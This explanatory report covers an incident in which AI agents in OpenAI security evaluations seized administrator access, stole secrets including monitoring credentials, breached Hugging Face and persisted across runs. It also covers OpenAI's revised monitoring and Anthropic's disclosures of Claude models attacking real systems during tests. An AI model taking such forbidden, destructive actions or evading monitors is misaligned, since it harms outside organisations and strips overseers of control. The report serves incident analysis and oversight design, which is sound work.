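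Agents could also have changed the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The day before, agents had gained administrator control of the cluster that ran Artifactory and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Wijk and colleagues found no successful deletion of messages and think that material changes were unlikely, but they can't rule them out.

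### Stopping the agents and finding the copies

A large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, but don't know which. The stoppage slowed the attack more than anything either company is known to have done before 13 July.

On 13 July, Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out of its systems. It also contacted Modal, which led to the agents losing access to the customer's machine. Hugging Face could not stop the agents, which were still running at OpenAI. One agent received an error message, assumed the service was overloaded, and decided to wait for it to recover.

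Stopping an agent also left its files in place. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had stored on Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 that day, about five and a half hours after the alert. During those hours, agents took control of a machine underneath the containers and created another administrator account.

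The clean-up continued for ten days. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas on Artifactory that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload that used a model from the research model's family. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version of the model.

The stolen data was harder to account for. OpenAI can follow one 731 MB benchmark file from Hugging Face to the Modal customer's machine and, a few hours later, into its own research environment. Hugging Face reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the benchmarks. But the agents also downloaded four of its private code repositories and left copies of various data on public services. Swarm traces reports finding links, still public more than two months after the attack,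 to code that contained Hugging Face API keys and other sensitive data. Hugging Face had revoked the keys in July, but internal details in the same files were still exposed.

### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI has since changed how it monitors research and testing:

- It is adding sensors on host machines to detect unusual workloads and attempts to gain extra permissions.
- Its reasoning monitors now run on training and evaluations too, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools.
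- Besides its 30-minute goal for notifying staff, it has set a limit for their response. If the teams it pages can't conclusively dismiss an alert within another 30 minutes, it expects them to pause the activity.
- It is building tools to halt evaluations across the company by agent, workload or type of test, and to end them automatically if nobody answers a page.

OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because, by the time agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server, they had been exchanging messages on the rebuilt Artifactory for two and a half days, and their reasoning was explicit. But OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. It also gives no figure for how often the same monitors page staff about harmless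 activity, and a team that gets many false alarms may respond less carefully to a real one.

Detection also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and let the run continue. Teams are now expected to pause anything they can't dismiss, which addresses that failure and may matter more than the extra sensors.

The agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, and by 05:04, 26 minutes later, they had posted production credentials on the message board. A monitor that noticed the attack at 04:38 could have met OpenAI's thirty-minute notification goal and still been too late to keep those credentials from spreading.

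### Claude models in real systems during tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environments to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt to conceal anything in these four cases.

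The falsification that complicated OpenAI's records was therefore less of a concern here than how to interpret the actions. A monitor that also treated the targets as simulated would have had little reason to flag an attack on one, because attacking them was the assigned task. To recognise the problem, the monitor would have had to compare the addresses the model contacted with a list of the test's own machines. A network rule based on the same list could have blocked the connection.

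Anthropic's search of its transcripts for signs of internet access was a rougher version of this comparison. Such a search can find a crossing long after it happened, but it can't stop one. Anthropic relied on Claude for the closer reading, much as the METR and Redwood investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol.
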